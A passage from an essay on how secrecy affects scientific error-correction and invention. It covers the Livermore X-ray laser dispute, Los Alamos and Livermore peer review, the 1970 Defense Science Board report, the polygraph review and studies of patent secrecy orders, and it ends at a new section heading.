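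Livermore's method of measuring the laser's brightness had a fault. It relied on the glow from beryllium reflectors placed in the laser's path, but the bomb also heated the reflectors, and oxygen in them gave off light that was easy to mistake for the effect of the laser. Soon after the December 1983 test, the Livermore physicist George Maenchen warned colleagues that nobody could tell the two apart without a separate calibration. Los Alamos scientists measured a laser by other methods in August 1984 and saw little sign that it worked. After Livermore reported a spectacular success in March 1985, the Los Alamos scientists identified the same fault that Maenchen had and confirmed it in a test of their own.

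In April 1985 Wood briefed the CIA using the uncorrected results, which Livermore revised that summer. According to GAO's earlier report, *SDI Program* (1986), Livermore gave the missile defence office the revised data in July, one month after a briefing based on the old data. Press reports at the time disputed this and quoted people who complained that the July briefing had used the old charts. A test in December 1985 showed that the beam was dimmer than Livermore had believed.

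Insiders found the measurement fault, and the laboratory corrected its results about a year and a half after Maenchen's warning. The 1986 audit stressed that the people the press had called critics were participants in the programme or its peer reviewers. None of them doubted that the laser had worked, but they questioned how powerful it was. Competition between the two laboratories evidently helped, because Los Alamos had its own instruments and its staff did not work for Batzel.

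The public had much less information. *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that officials could not comment on the accuracy of a magazine's report of a new defect in the laser's focusing element, because much of the research was secret, but that they were satisfied with the programme's progress. In November 1985 an editorial in the same newspaper, *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’*, objected that Livermore was going ahead with a $30 million test when it could wait six months to a year for a better instrument. The auditors concluded that there was no need to wait, and that the instrument had no "design flaw" as such. They added that they could not explain the basis for the second conclusion in an unclassified document, so readers without a clearance had to decide whether to trust it.

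Exaggerated claims about the laser were harder to correct than the measurements. Woodruff resigned from his post in October 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*, he later said the laboratory had forced him out and reduced him to entry-level status, and the University of California, which ran Livermore, promised him a suitable job. Opponents of the missile defence programme made the dispute public in 1987, and a congressman asked for the inquiry that produced the 1988 report.

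In that report, the auditors found that Livermore's official statements, including Woodruff's own, resembled most of the claims he objected to. Three weeks after Teller's first letter, Woodruff wrote in a memorandum to Keyworth and others that two of the three results were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. He also noted that nobody could judge the weapon's feasibility without more experiments.

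The auditors checked whether Teller's and Wood's statements departed from the laboratory's official position, but not whether the statements or that position were true. The inquiry would therefore have found nothing wrong if everyone at Livermore had been equally overoptimistic. Scientists at the laboratory who knew the programme disagreed about whether the claims were accurate. *National Lab Briefs*, in The Scientist, reported that a congressman called the auditors' report misleading and biased and demanded a retraction, which the auditors refused.

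The week after the report appeared, Energy Secretary John Herrington said he backed Teller and that scientists should settle such disputes inside the laboratory (Los Angeles Times, *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). Woodruff had already tried to settle his dispute there. It fits Kantrowitz's description of a cherished error fairly well, since the outcome depended on the director's preferences about letters and on Teller's access to senior officials. The technical facts were also not completely one-sided.

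Open work on X-ray lasers in the same period allows a comparison. In 1972 a group at the University of Utah claimed to have made one, but the excitement faded quickly when other laboratories could not reproduce the result. Livermore also had an unclassified project, which used a large conventional laser instead of a bomb. Its scientists announced success in October 1984 with evidence from more than 100 shots, according to Physics Today's *Livermore group reports soft x-ray laser*, and a Princeton group presented its own X-ray laser at the same meeting.

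Secrecy explains only part of this difference. The bomb destroyed the laser and many of the instruments in every test, two of the early tests produced no useful measurements because equipment failed, and repeating a test cost tens of millions of dollars. Few outsiders could have replicated the experiment even if Livermore had published everything. But they could have read the data and noticed that the reflectors were uncalibrated.

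Outsiders could also judge the weapon, at least roughly, without secret data. In 1987, after an 18-month study, an American Physical Society panel concluded that such beam weapons would have to perform far beyond existing technology. According to The Scientist's *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, the panel estimated that it would take at least ten more years of research just to decide whether they were feasible. If Teller's letter to Nitze had been public, any of these physicists could have challenged it within days.

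### Free discussion inside the fence

The Manhattan Project built working atomic bombs in about three years while keeping the work secret from nearly everyone, which is evidence against the claim that secrecy cripples research. The head of Los Alamos National Laboratory's classification office, quoted in the laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), credits the project's success to a "true classification culture". Staff may have kept secrets well, but that doesn't explain how they solved the physics.

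General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, wanted strict compartmentalisation and later called it the heart of security. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, persuaded him to relax it there. Oppenheimer held a weekly colloquium where scientists from any group could hear about the laboratory's main problems. Groves disliked the colloquium but let it continue, while restricting contact with the project's other sites. The physicist Edward Condon resigned as Oppenheimer's deputy after about six weeks, partly because he still found the security rules too strict.

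The laboratory recognised its largest false start quickly. It had planned to make a plutonium bomb by firing one piece of plutonium into another. In the spring of 1944 a group under Emilio Segrè tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it emitted so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start too early. Oppenheimer abandoned the design in July and reorganised the laboratory the next month around implosion, which a small group had been studying since 1943. A test of the new design succeeded within a year. Six years later, the laboratory took about a year just to show that the Super wouldn't work.

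Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, told two stories about places where people knew less. In one, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant in Tennessee did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes an accidental chain reaction much easier to start. They were storing uranium solutions in dangerous quantities until Segrè visited and noticed. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to them, and they redesigned the plant.

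In the other story, the young technicians who ran the calculating machines at Los Alamos had completed three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer obtained permission for Feynman to tell them, they completed nine in three months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and the technicians had also become more practised and found better methods, so the ninefold increase in speed isn't a reliable measure of the effect of telling them. At Oak Ridge, however, compartmentalisation clearly caused an error, which an informed visitor caught.

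Oppenheimer's arrangement also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked at Los Alamos from 1944 and passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. Free discussion let him learn more than he could have under strict compartments.

Wartime Los Alamos also had unusual advantages that later laboratories could not copy. It brought together many of the best physicists alive, most of whom had trained in open universities and expected to return to them. They had an urgent goal and almost unlimited money. The case is equally compatible with Kantrowitz's view that secrecy does little damage in a new organisation and with the view that it does little damage wherever colleagues can argue freely.

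### Errors that nobody outside heard about

Segrè's discovery was a serious setback but caused no scandal, and it is well known mainly because the Manhattan Project is one of the most studied episodes in the history of science. A similar discovery at a less famous laboratory in 1965 might still be classified. Martin, Naylor and Staley (2023), in *Secret Science*, note that secret research probably rivals any other major sector of science in hours worked, but is hard to document because its records stay classified for decades. Few historians have clearances, and those with clearances face limits on what they can publish.

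Outsiders know about these errors because the Allies captured the German reports, Bravo's fallout reached a foreign fishing boat, and, in the X-ray laser dispute, Woodruff filed a grievance and political opponents of the programme publicised it. An error that a colleague caught over lunch would not have become public in any of these ways, so the known cases probably make closed research look worse at correcting itself than it is. But the known cases also leave out false results that nobody ever caught, and that omission would make closed research look better than it is.

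To compare closed and open research fairly, we would need to know how many errors each made and how long those errors lasted. If the weapons laboratories caught 500 other errors within a month for every error like the Super, their record would be excellent by the standards of most sciences, but if they caught only five, it would be poor. The four cases are equally compatible with either ratio.

Case histories can still show where the process failed. Hanle found the boron, but his result did not reach Bothe. Maenchen found the fault in the measurements more than a year before Wood briefed the CIA on faulty results. In both programmes somebody competent had noticed the problem, so more talented staff would not have helped much. Both programmes lacked a reliable way for a correction to reach the people relying on the mistake.

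## Official reviews of science inside classified laboratories

Managers of secret laboratories have long known that results need to circulate and be checked, and since the 1940s they have built private versions of the journals, conferences and referees that open science relies on. The US government has also asked several panels of scientists to judge how well secret research works. Panel members with clearances could see ordinary, current work, including mistakes that colleagues caught early, so their judgements may avoid some of the distortion in the famous cases.

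### Journals that few people can read

The historian Peter Westwick writes in *Secret Science* (2000) that American scientists accepted secrecy after the Second World War for both practical and patriotic reasons. He describes a "classified community" in the national laboratories, with its own secret conferences, secret publications and interlocking committees.

News seems to travel less well inside such a community than in an open one, though in principle it can do everything an open one does with fewer people. In laboratories that do open research, much of the news arrives through a "gatekeeper", a well-connected person who talks to colleagues elsewhere and passes on what they say. Quist cites a 1973 study of classified research that found no sign of gatekeepers. Information travelled mostly in written secret reports, perhaps because of compartmentalisation. Such reports can convey finished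 results, but they are a poor way to learn that someone else has already tried an idea and failed.

The US defence establishment has had a secret, refereed journal since 1969. In 1985 a task force called it "mission essential" and recommended keeping it with some changes, according to *Journal of Defense Research*, The Black Vault's collection of released documents about the journal.

The intelligence agencies started a similar journal for cybersecurity in 2013. The call for papers, NITRD's *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering (JSCoRE)*, explained that researchers had until then had no widely recognised, high-quality and secure place to publish secret cybersecurity research. The agencies had by then been doing such research for decades. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity* reports that the NSA released the contents lists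 of the first three volumes on request but blacked out many of the titles, including one that congressional auditors had already cited in a public report.

The agencies evidently saw a need for peer review, but outsiders can't tell whether the journal provides it because they don't know how many papers its referees reject or how often later papers correct earlier ones.

### How Los Alamos and Livermore check each other

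The American Physical Society's *Secrecy and Physics* reports the historian Peter Galison's view that mistrust was the underlying reason for creating Livermore, the second weapons laboratory. In his view, this mistrust arose from the tension between keeping information secret and exchanging it. Livermore gave the government a second group of people who could do the same work.

Independent expert reviewers are scarce in a secret field. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) defines a traditional peer reviewer as an expert who is independent of the work but could have done it. Most people who meet that definition for the nuclear part of an American warhead work at Los Alamos or Livermore. A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts and has no full counterpart in the country. All three belong to the National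 Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US warheads.

During the Cold War, the two design teams competed for each new weapon, and a nuclear test settled whether a design worked, regardless of the designers' reputation or rank. The United States carried out more than a thousand tests between 1945 and 1992, when it stopped. The National Academies committee calls a test in some sense the ultimate "peer review", and notes that results sometimes differed strikingly from the best predictions. But a test is a crude check, since it can show that a bomb failed without showing why. The committee thought that tests would have revealed few, if any, of the problems that reviewers have found since 1992.

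Without tests, designers have to rely on computer simulations, and no simulation of a nuclear explosion is perfect. The two laboratories therefore use different programs and different physical models. They even calculate differently how plutonium responds to pressure and heat. Since 2008 they have used these differences in a yearly review of each weapon:

1. The director of the laboratory responsible for the weapon chooses questions about its safety, reliability or effectiveness.
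2. A team at the other laboratory examines them with its own computer model of the weapon.
3. The team simulates the weapon's performance, compares it with the military requirements and reports directly to the director who asked.
4. The director gets a response from the laboratory's own designers, and uses both documents in an annual letter on the state of the weapon.

If the two teams get similar answers by different methods, both laboratories tend to trust the result. If the answers differ, they look for the reason, and usually learn something about the weapon. A separate "red team" of people from all three laboratories, required by law since 2003, challenges the assumptions in each assessment.

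This arrangement provides some of what the X-ray laser programme lacked. The reviewers do not work for the director whose weapon they are reviewing, and they report directly to top leadership. No funding decision depends on their report, so neither team has much to lose by being frank.

The arrangement works only while the laboratories stay different. Staff now move between them, and officials encourage them to share programs and methods. Some observers told the National Academies committee that this could compromise the laboratories' independence. If both adopted the same model of plutonium, for example, their agreement would be only weak evidence that their results were correct.

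### What the National Academies found

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed these laboratories three times in four years. Their 2012 report, on management, came from a committee led by the physicists Charles Shank and Kumar Patel. It described a broken relationship between the laboratories and the NNSA, and warned that distrust and excessive oversight could damage the research. The 2013 report assessed the science and engineering. It found no weakness serious enough to stop the laboratories from certifying the weapons, but raised concerns about old facilities and the growing difficulty of doing experiments.

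The 2015 committee examined how the laboratories check their work. Congress ordered the study and the NNSA sponsored it. The members came from universities, industry and national laboratories. All had security clearances and had dealt with the laboratories directly or indirectly, which gave them insight into the special circumstances of weapons work. They visited each laboratory and heard classified presentations where necessary. They sent their questions in advance, but each laboratory chose its own speakers, and senior managers from all three attended every visit. A junior designer who thought the laboratories' reviews were useless might not have been invited to speak, and if invited would have had to say so in front of senior managers.

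The committee concluded that peer review at the laboratories was generally "healthy and robust". Each laboratory estimated that it took part in about 800 reviews a year of nuclear weapons or the science behind them. About half involved only the laboratory's own staff. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter included somebody from outside the weapons complex. These figures are approximate because the laboratories did not all count reviews the same way.

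Some of the most useful reviewers had little experience of weapons. At Sandia, in-house reviews missed a mathematical error in the design of a safety signal. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem. Los Alamos and Livermore had also disagreed for some time about how much ageing affects plutonium. Someone with experience of nuclear fuel, but not of weapons, suggested an approach that both laboratories adopted. The committee warned that a group made up only of insiders may be too close to a programme to see its subtle weaknesses, and urged Sandia to use more outside experts.

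The committee also looked for cases in which peer review had failed to find a problem, and found no clear examples. This offers limited reassurance, because nobody could have listed an error that every reviewer missed. Sandia's in-house reviewers did miss an error, and that case counts as a success only because an outsider then caught it.

Peer review had seldom led to a major change of course. The committee thought this was partly because the laboratories' teams are good and usually get things right. It also argued that designers often find their own mistakes while preparing for a review, so a list of what reviewers found leaves out much of the benefit. Both explanations are plausible, but reviews that missed serious problems would also have led to few major changes, and the committee had no independent count of errors to rule this out.

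Finding a fault did not guarantee a fix. In one case at Sandia, internal reviewers noticed that a part was deteriorating, but they lacked strong enough evidence to persuade the production team to pay for a full solution. In other cases the customer, the Air Force or the Navy, decided not to act on a recommendation. The committee suggested cost and competing priorities as possible reasons.

The committee was much more worried about design. No design competition had gone from a new idea to a working prototype since 1992. The number of staff with hands-on experience of designing and testing nuclear weapons was falling, and the committee expected it to reach zero within "the next decade or so". It proposed regular competitions, perhaps every five years, to build prototypes that would never enter the arsenal.

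In a competition in the 2000s, two teams produced designs for a new "reliable replacement warhead", then criticised each other's work at a large meeting with officials from the NNSA and the Defense Department. The criticism improved both designs but left deep resentment at the laboratories, and Congress cancelled the programme before anybody built a prototype. Scientists whose field has only one customer have good reason to dislike being criticised in front of it. The committee thought the technical experts should have been able to argue among themselves first.

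The laboratories lost design experience because of the test moratorium and the lack of orders for new warheads, not because of secrecy. But weapons designers have nowhere else to practise, whereas in an open field universities and companies can maintain a skill after the government loses interest.

### The 1970 report on secrecy

The most radical official criticism of classification came from people who had spent much of their careers doing classified work. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Defense Department, set up a nine-member task force under Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences. Its members included Edward Teller, the physicist Marshall Rosenbluth, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, and William McLean, who had led the development of the Sidewinder missile. Jack Ruina and Robert Sproull had each run the Pentagon's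 advanced research agency, and Alexander Flax had run the spy satellite office, whose existence was still secret. The other two were William McMillan, a scientist who had advised the military, and Gerald Tape, who helped write the report and, as the Board's chair, recommended it to the government.

The department asked the task force how long departmental secrets lasted. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised against counting on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital. Rivals would learn the information by spying or discover it themselves. The task force also suspected that classification sometimes kept information from America's friends more effectively than from its enemies.

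It concluded that the government could profitably reduce the amount of classified scientific and technical information by "perhaps as much as 90 percent", through classifying less and for shorter periods. It proposed the following changes:

- Basic research and most early development should be open. Secrecy is most useful close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques.
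- Anyone who classifies a document should justify it in writing and set a date for its release, generally one to five years away. Much top-secret technical information then took twelve years to become open.
- Officials should be wary of "special access" rules, which restrict a subject to a short list of people. The task force examined one such case, a programme called Eighth Card, and decided that the restriction should never have applied.

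Some members wanted complete openness, even if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate, but the task force as a whole judged this impractical. It accepted secrecy for war plans, intelligence sources and weaknesses in weapons already in use. It sensibly warned that secrecy about weaknesses must not stop people from recognising or fixing them. It also argued that officials could guard a small number of secrets more carefully than a large number.

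It said less about the quality of secret research, but observed that isolation, limited accountability to scientific peers and trouble with recruitment were contributing to a decline in classified work. One member predicted that American weapons research would become little better than mediocre within a decade if the trends continued.

The government had heard some of this in 1945, when a committee that included Oppenheimer and the physicists Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton advised on which of the Manhattan Project's results to release. According to Quist, its members thought that if war was likely within five or ten years, there were probably good reasons to keep close control of much scientific information, but that doing so would weaken the country "disastrously" in perhaps twenty years. Kantrowitz later made a similar argument. The committee's prediction was not properly tested, because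 the government released a great deal of information in the following years.

The advice of 1970 had limited effect on the volume of secrets. Galison's *Removing Knowledge* estimates that in a single year in the early 2000s the US government classified about 330 million pages, around three times as many as it declassified. Most of those pages were presumably not science, so the estimate doesn't measure how much technical secrecy remained.

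### Do the task force's examples support its conclusion?

The estimate of one to five years was openly a guess, and the evidence for it is mixed. Two of GCHQ's three leads over academics in the early 1970s fell within that range, but differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. The task force cited the hydrogen bomb as an example of failed secrecy because, it said, Britain and China were not "long delayed" in building their own. Britain tested one in 1957, five years after the United States, and China tested one in 1967, nearly fifteen years after.

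The task force also claimed that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret. Its first example was that an atomic bomb can be made to work, which the United States revealed by using one. Any such list will omit secrets that are still being kept. In 1970, for example, the British public still did not know that its government had broken the German Enigma cipher during the war, and most people learned of it only in 1974. But a Soviet spy had found out during the war, which fits the task force's suspicion about friends and enemies.

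The task force gave three examples to show that openness speeds up technology. The first was microwave electronics and computing, where it said the American lead grew greatly after the government decided in 1946 to release its wartime research. Quist repeats this claim, but his source is the task force, so he adds no independent evidence. The release probably helped, but thousands of engineers also returned to civilian work at about the same time, and industry wanted the products. The task force had no similar field that stayed secret for comparison.

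Britain provides a partial comparison, which the task force could not have used because the British government kept Colossus, its wartime codebreaking machine, secret until the 1970s. Outsiders could not learn from the design, but some of the people who had worked with it later helped build early computers at Manchester, where a machine ran the first stored program in 1948. People can evidently carry knowledge out of a secret project, though it reaches fewer places than it would if published.

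The task force said that civilian research on nuclear reactors accelerated at home and abroad after the government declassified the field in the mid-1950s. But in the same years the government also allowed private companies to own reactors, under a 1954 law, and began to subsidise them. The pressurised-water reactor, which became the most common type in the world, came largely from the US Navy's secret submarine programme. Seitz, the task force's chairman, had once been less enthusiastic about openness. After an international conference on atomic energy in 1955, he and the physicist Eugene Wigner, whom the task force also consulted, warned that the United States would struggle to stay ahead if the other side learned everything and revealed nothing.

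The last example, the transistor, rests on a guess about what would have happened without open research. The task force thought it "highly questionable" that the technology would have developed so well without essentially open research. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in December 1947, kept it secret for about six months, then announced it and later taught other companies how to make it. Many firms improved the device, and it is hard to imagine them doing so if the armed forces had classified it.

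All three technologies therefore began with a period of secrecy, from six months to more than a decade, and spread after it was lifted. These cases support the proposal for short time limits better than the proposal to leave early research unclassified from the start. The task force also chose only cases in which openness went well. It left out spy satellites, which developed very quickly in secret and which Flax could have described to the other members if they had the right clearances.

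The figure of 90% does not follow from the examples. The task force acknowledged that it had lacked the time and staff to explore the whole subject, had looked at classification procedures in only a few cases, and had not considered the cost of security. Its judgement still deserves some weight, since nine people with long experience of secret programmes agreed that most technical secrecy was doing more harm than good. But it is expert opinion about the speed of development, and not a measurement of how many errors occur in secret research.

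### A panel that could count: the polygraph

One official review, the National Research Council's 2003 report on the polygraph, or lie detector, did have published studies to examine. A polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning, and an examiner infers from the recordings whether the person is lying. Interpretability researchers face a similar difficulty, because a convincing reading of a model's internal activity may also be wrong.

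The Energy Department commissioned the review after it began using polygraphs to screen staff at the weapons laboratories. The committee, under the statistician Stephen Fienberg, found 57 studies good enough to use. The studies suggested that, on questions about a specific incident, the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly. Almost none tested the agencies' main intended use, screening large numbers of employees for unknown spies.

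The committee calculated the likely results of screening 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, using an optimistic assumption about the test's accuracy. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, about 1,600 innocent people would also fail. If they set it so that only about 40 innocent people failed, eight of the spies would pass.

Polygraph errors are unusually hard to detect. An examiner who thinks a person has failed will press for a confession, and a confession confirms the result. A liar who passes isn't pressed, so the mistake may never be recorded. A study that uses confessions to decide who was lying will therefore make the polygraph look more accurate than it is.

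The security and law-enforcement agencies that used the polygraph had sponsored much of the research on it. The committee found that most of the relevant studies fell below the standard civilian science agencies normally require for funding. Polygraph research had developed in relative isolation from psychology and physiology and had gained little from advances in either. After decades, the field still lacked a good theory of why the method should work.

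This is the clearest official finding of low quality in security research. Secrecy can explain only part of the low quality, because the committee was mostly judging studies that outsiders could read, and academic critics had attacked the polygraph for years. Sponsors who already believed in the polygraph had little reason to pay for studies that might discredit it, and critics could not make them stop using it. A closed field would have the same problem with its sponsors and would also have fewer critics.

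### What insiders said

People who work in secret laboratories sometimes describe them much more harshly than review panels do. The best-known complaint comes from a young weapons designer at Los Alamos, who said the work had no peer review and no jury, and that "People can do very bad technical work here and nobody knows." He thought his colleagues mistook the physics of 1955 for the state of the art, and he hoped to leave. The quotation originally comes from Debra Rosenthal's 1990 book *At the Heart of the Bomb*, which does not name him and calls him disgruntled. It also appears in *Working with Secrets*, a web page by the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons.

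Many scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia also felt isolated. They told Rosenthal that classified work had cut them off from mainstream research, and some said that academics refused to send them drafts of papers. Isolation may cause bad work, but the designer gave no example of a wrong result.

His complaint and the favourable report of 2015 can both be accurate. Rosenthal's book appeared while nuclear tests were still being held, when extensive reviews were less frequent and less formal, according to the National Academies. The laboratories strengthened these reviews after 1992 because they could no longer use nuclear tests as a final check. The two accounts also come from people with opposite interests. The designer wanted to leave, and the committee heard mainly from senior staff, who were responsible for the system they were describing.

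Other quotations have lost their original context. Quist writes that "more recently" a research manager at a weapons laboratory had seen "far more progress" in unclassified fields than in classified ones. His notes attribute this to Sidney Fernbach, the head of computing at Livermore, and date it to 1966, decades before Quist's book. The journal of the National Classification Management Society (1966) lists Fernbach on a panel about science and classification that year. Connelly (2023) took the line from Quist for *The Declassification Engine*, a history of American government secrecy. Fernbach was well placed to compare the two kinds of research, but he worked in computing, where commercial demand was driving very rapid progress in open work.

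Quist also quotes the claim that in wartime "the best security lies in speed", which supposedly comes from a 1946 government report. He found it in a speech printed twenty years later, and the speaker had not identified the report. The idea may be right, but readers can't check who first wrote it or what evidence it was based on.

Some testimony is hearsay between rivals. In interview notes held by the American Institute of Physics, a physicist who had consulted for Los Alamos recalls people there telling him that Livermore's X-ray laser "was a fake" and that Livermore was misreading its own data. There is some support for the claim that Livermore misread its data, but the programme's own critics did not go as far as calling the laser a fake.

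## Measured effects of secrecy on later invention

The 1970 task force argued that openness speeds up technology, but it had no similar field that had stayed secret to use as a comparison. Economists have since found better comparisons in natural experiments, in which a law or a war suddenly changed who could read a body of research. Most of their studies use patents, because each patent has a filing date and an owner, and modern patents also list the earlier patents they resemble.

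### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to issue secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their patent applications. The office also stopped examining these applications, so the inventors got no patents. By the end of the war it had issued about 11,200 orders, roughly one for every 25 applications. Orders were much easier to impose than to lift (Gross 2022, *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*). Reviewers from four agencies considered the applications that patent examiners had flagged. A single reviewer could trigger an order, but all four agencies had to agree before the office would lift it. Inventors could not appeal, and those who disobeyed risked two years in prison.

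The government lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 might have been secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross found records of 8,475 orders, of which 6,353 covered applications that had become patents by 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which stayed secret after the war.

Reviewers picked out important inventions for secrecy, and the secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents from the same year and technical class. Because a simple comparison of secret and open patents would therefore be misleading, Gross measured how the gap between them changed with the filing date. If long secrecy does lasting harm, secret patents filed in 1940 should do worse, relative to open patents from the same year, than secret patents filed in 1945.

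The table shows the results for patent owners who had no research contract with the government's wartime science agency. The second column covers all secret patents and shows how much longer they took to be granted than open ones. The third shows the change in the chance that any later patent cited a secret one, relative to 1940 and to open patents. The true change probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate.

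| Year filed | Extra wait for a grant | Change in chance of citation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | Baseline |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | +2.6 points (4.1) |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | +4.8 points (3.8) |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +8.6 points (4.2) |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | +6.9 points (4.4) |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +12.9 points (4.4) |

The change between 1940 and 1945 is about 13 percentage points (plausible range 4 to 22), which is large given that only 14% of all patents in this group never received a citation. Patents that the reviewers considered but left open show no such pattern. Secrecy also made no difference to how often owners cited their own earlier patents, which makes sense because the owners already knew about those patents.

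For the wartime contractors, however, Gross found no clear effect. His estimate is −1.6 points with a standard error of 4, which does not rule out a loss of up to about 6 points from long secrecy. He found no clear effect in the full sample either, so the main result depends on splitting it. The split is reasonable because contractors could get permission to show secret inventions to military suppliers. If that explains the difference, allowing a fairly small group of approved readers can preserve much of the later work. But contractors also had a government customer and probably differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

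Patents kept secret longer received fewer citations from patents filed three or four years after them, but the difference then faded. Gross concludes that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-on inventions, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

US patents did not list citations until 1947, so the citation counts miss the earliest follow-on work. As a check, Gross traced words that first appeared in patent titles during the war. New words from patents with long secrecy orders also spread less. Fewer than 100 of the 1,143 new words came from secret patents, so the check supports the direction of the effect but gives little evidence of its size.

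### Firms that left the field

A secrecy order also deprived the inventor of income. Gross studied firms and other patent owners that had patented in a technical field before the war and later received at least one secrecy order there. Owners whose wartime applications in the field were all made secret became 27 percentage points less likely to patent there in 1946–50 (standard error 9), compared with owners who had almost none made secret. The drop was 40 points (standard error 11) among non-contractors and 67 points (standard error 15) among owners with fewer than 20 prewar patents. The overall effect was still about 25 points in the late 1950s.

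Some of these firms may have kept inventing but stopped applying for patents. Gross thinks they did less research, based on the reasonable but indirect argument that small firms reacted most, while large firms are the ones that tend to switch between patents and trade secrets.

Secrecy orders also kept products off the market. Gross searched five Du Pont catalogues from 1938 to the mid-1950s for 572 chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that had never faced a secrecy review appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups.

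Gross could not measure how much secrecy reduced American invention overall. The fields with the most secrecy orders, such as radar and synthetic rubber, were growing unusually fast both before and after the war. This suggests the overall loss may have been limited, but there are no similar fields without secrecy orders to compare them with.

### Whether the secrets stayed secret

The orders seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross counted how often new words from the patents appeared each year in other patents and in the books Google has scanned. Before 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from open ones. In 1945 the use of words from secret patents jumped, and it remained higher until at least 1955. In the scanned books, there was no such jump for words from patents that reviewers had considered for secrecy but left open.

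Secrecy orders were probably not the only cause. In a summary of the study, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples, and the atomic bombs alone would have put "fission" into many books in 1945. The government was also classifying its own work on the same subjects. The word counts are good evidence that the public did not read about these inventions, but they cannot show what foreign governments knew, since a spy like Klaus Fuchs passes on secrets without publishing anything.

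### Secrecy orders since 1951

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave the US government permanent power to issue secrecy orders in peacetime. Each order lasts a year and can be renewed. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) studied 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 whose secrecy orders the government later lifted.

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so researchers looked instead at citations to the older patents that each secret patent had cited. Suppose a secret patent improves on an old radar design. If the improvement had been public, other inventors might have built on it, and some of their patents would have cited the old design too. A shortage of citations to the old design therefore suggests that this line of work has slowed.

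The comparison covered 505 older patents cited by a secret patent and 1,244 cited by an open one, excluding foreign owners and secrecy orders of three years or less. The two groups matched on technical class, filing year and citations received before the order. While the order was in force, the patents cited by a secret patent received 1.35 fewer citations on average than the others (standard error 0.24).

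De Rassenfosse and colleagues describe this as a fall of about 40%, relative to the whole sample's average of 3.31. The fall is 36% relative to the open group's average of 3.72, and 29% in a statistical model better suited to counts. About a third is a fair summary. Five years after the secret patents were published, the gap had grown to about 2.5 citations, so the affected lines of work had not caught up.

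Secrecy orders shorter than a year provide a useful test. They should have had no effect, because the office took about two years to grant a patent and published nothing before then. The estimated effect was close to zero.

Citations also fell in technical classes that had received no secrecy orders, which suggests that the fall was not due only to inventors in sensitive fields having stopped filing patents or having their own applications made secret. Firms without defence contracts saw a larger fall (0.90 citations, against an average of 1.26) than defence contractors did (0.60, against an average of 2.20). As in Gross's study, people without ties to the government seem to have lost the most.

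The drop in citations also varied with distance. Owners within 500 kilometres of the older patent's owner showed no clear drop, while those more than 1,000 kilometres away made 0.77 fewer citations. People nearby may already have had similar knowledge or learned what they needed in other ways.

### Publishing patent applications sooner

A law passed in 1999 reduced secrecy by requiring the US Patent Office to publish, after 18 months, most applications filed on or after 29 November 2000. The office had previously kept applications confidential until it granted a patent. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, warning that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

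*Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US patents with European patents on the same inventions. The European Patent Office had always published after 18 months, so the change in the law affected only the US patent in each pair. Because each pair covers a single invention, differences in quality cannot explain the result.

After the law took effect, US patents gained fewer citations than their twins over three years, but 5.7% more over five years and 14.7% more over ten. Hegde and colleagues count citations from publication. They attribute the early shortfall to the burst of attention that patents usually get when they are granted, which before the law came at the same time as publication. The first few citations also arrived 25% to 29% sooner, partly because the patents were published earlier.

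The laureates' fear does not seem to have come true for large companies. In the published version of the study, Hegde and colleagues estimate that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. Listed firms in fields with unusually long delays had the most secrecy to lose, yet they increased their research spending by 4% relative to less affected firms.

Other studies of the same law found similar effects. Baruffaldi and Simeth, in *Patents and knowledge diffusion*, also found more citations, and *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about ten months sooner. These studies are not fully independent, since they all rely on changes after the same date, which fell in the middle of the dot-com crash. The comparison with European twins is the best protection against mistaking effects of the crash for effects of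 the law.

### Scientists cut off by the First World War

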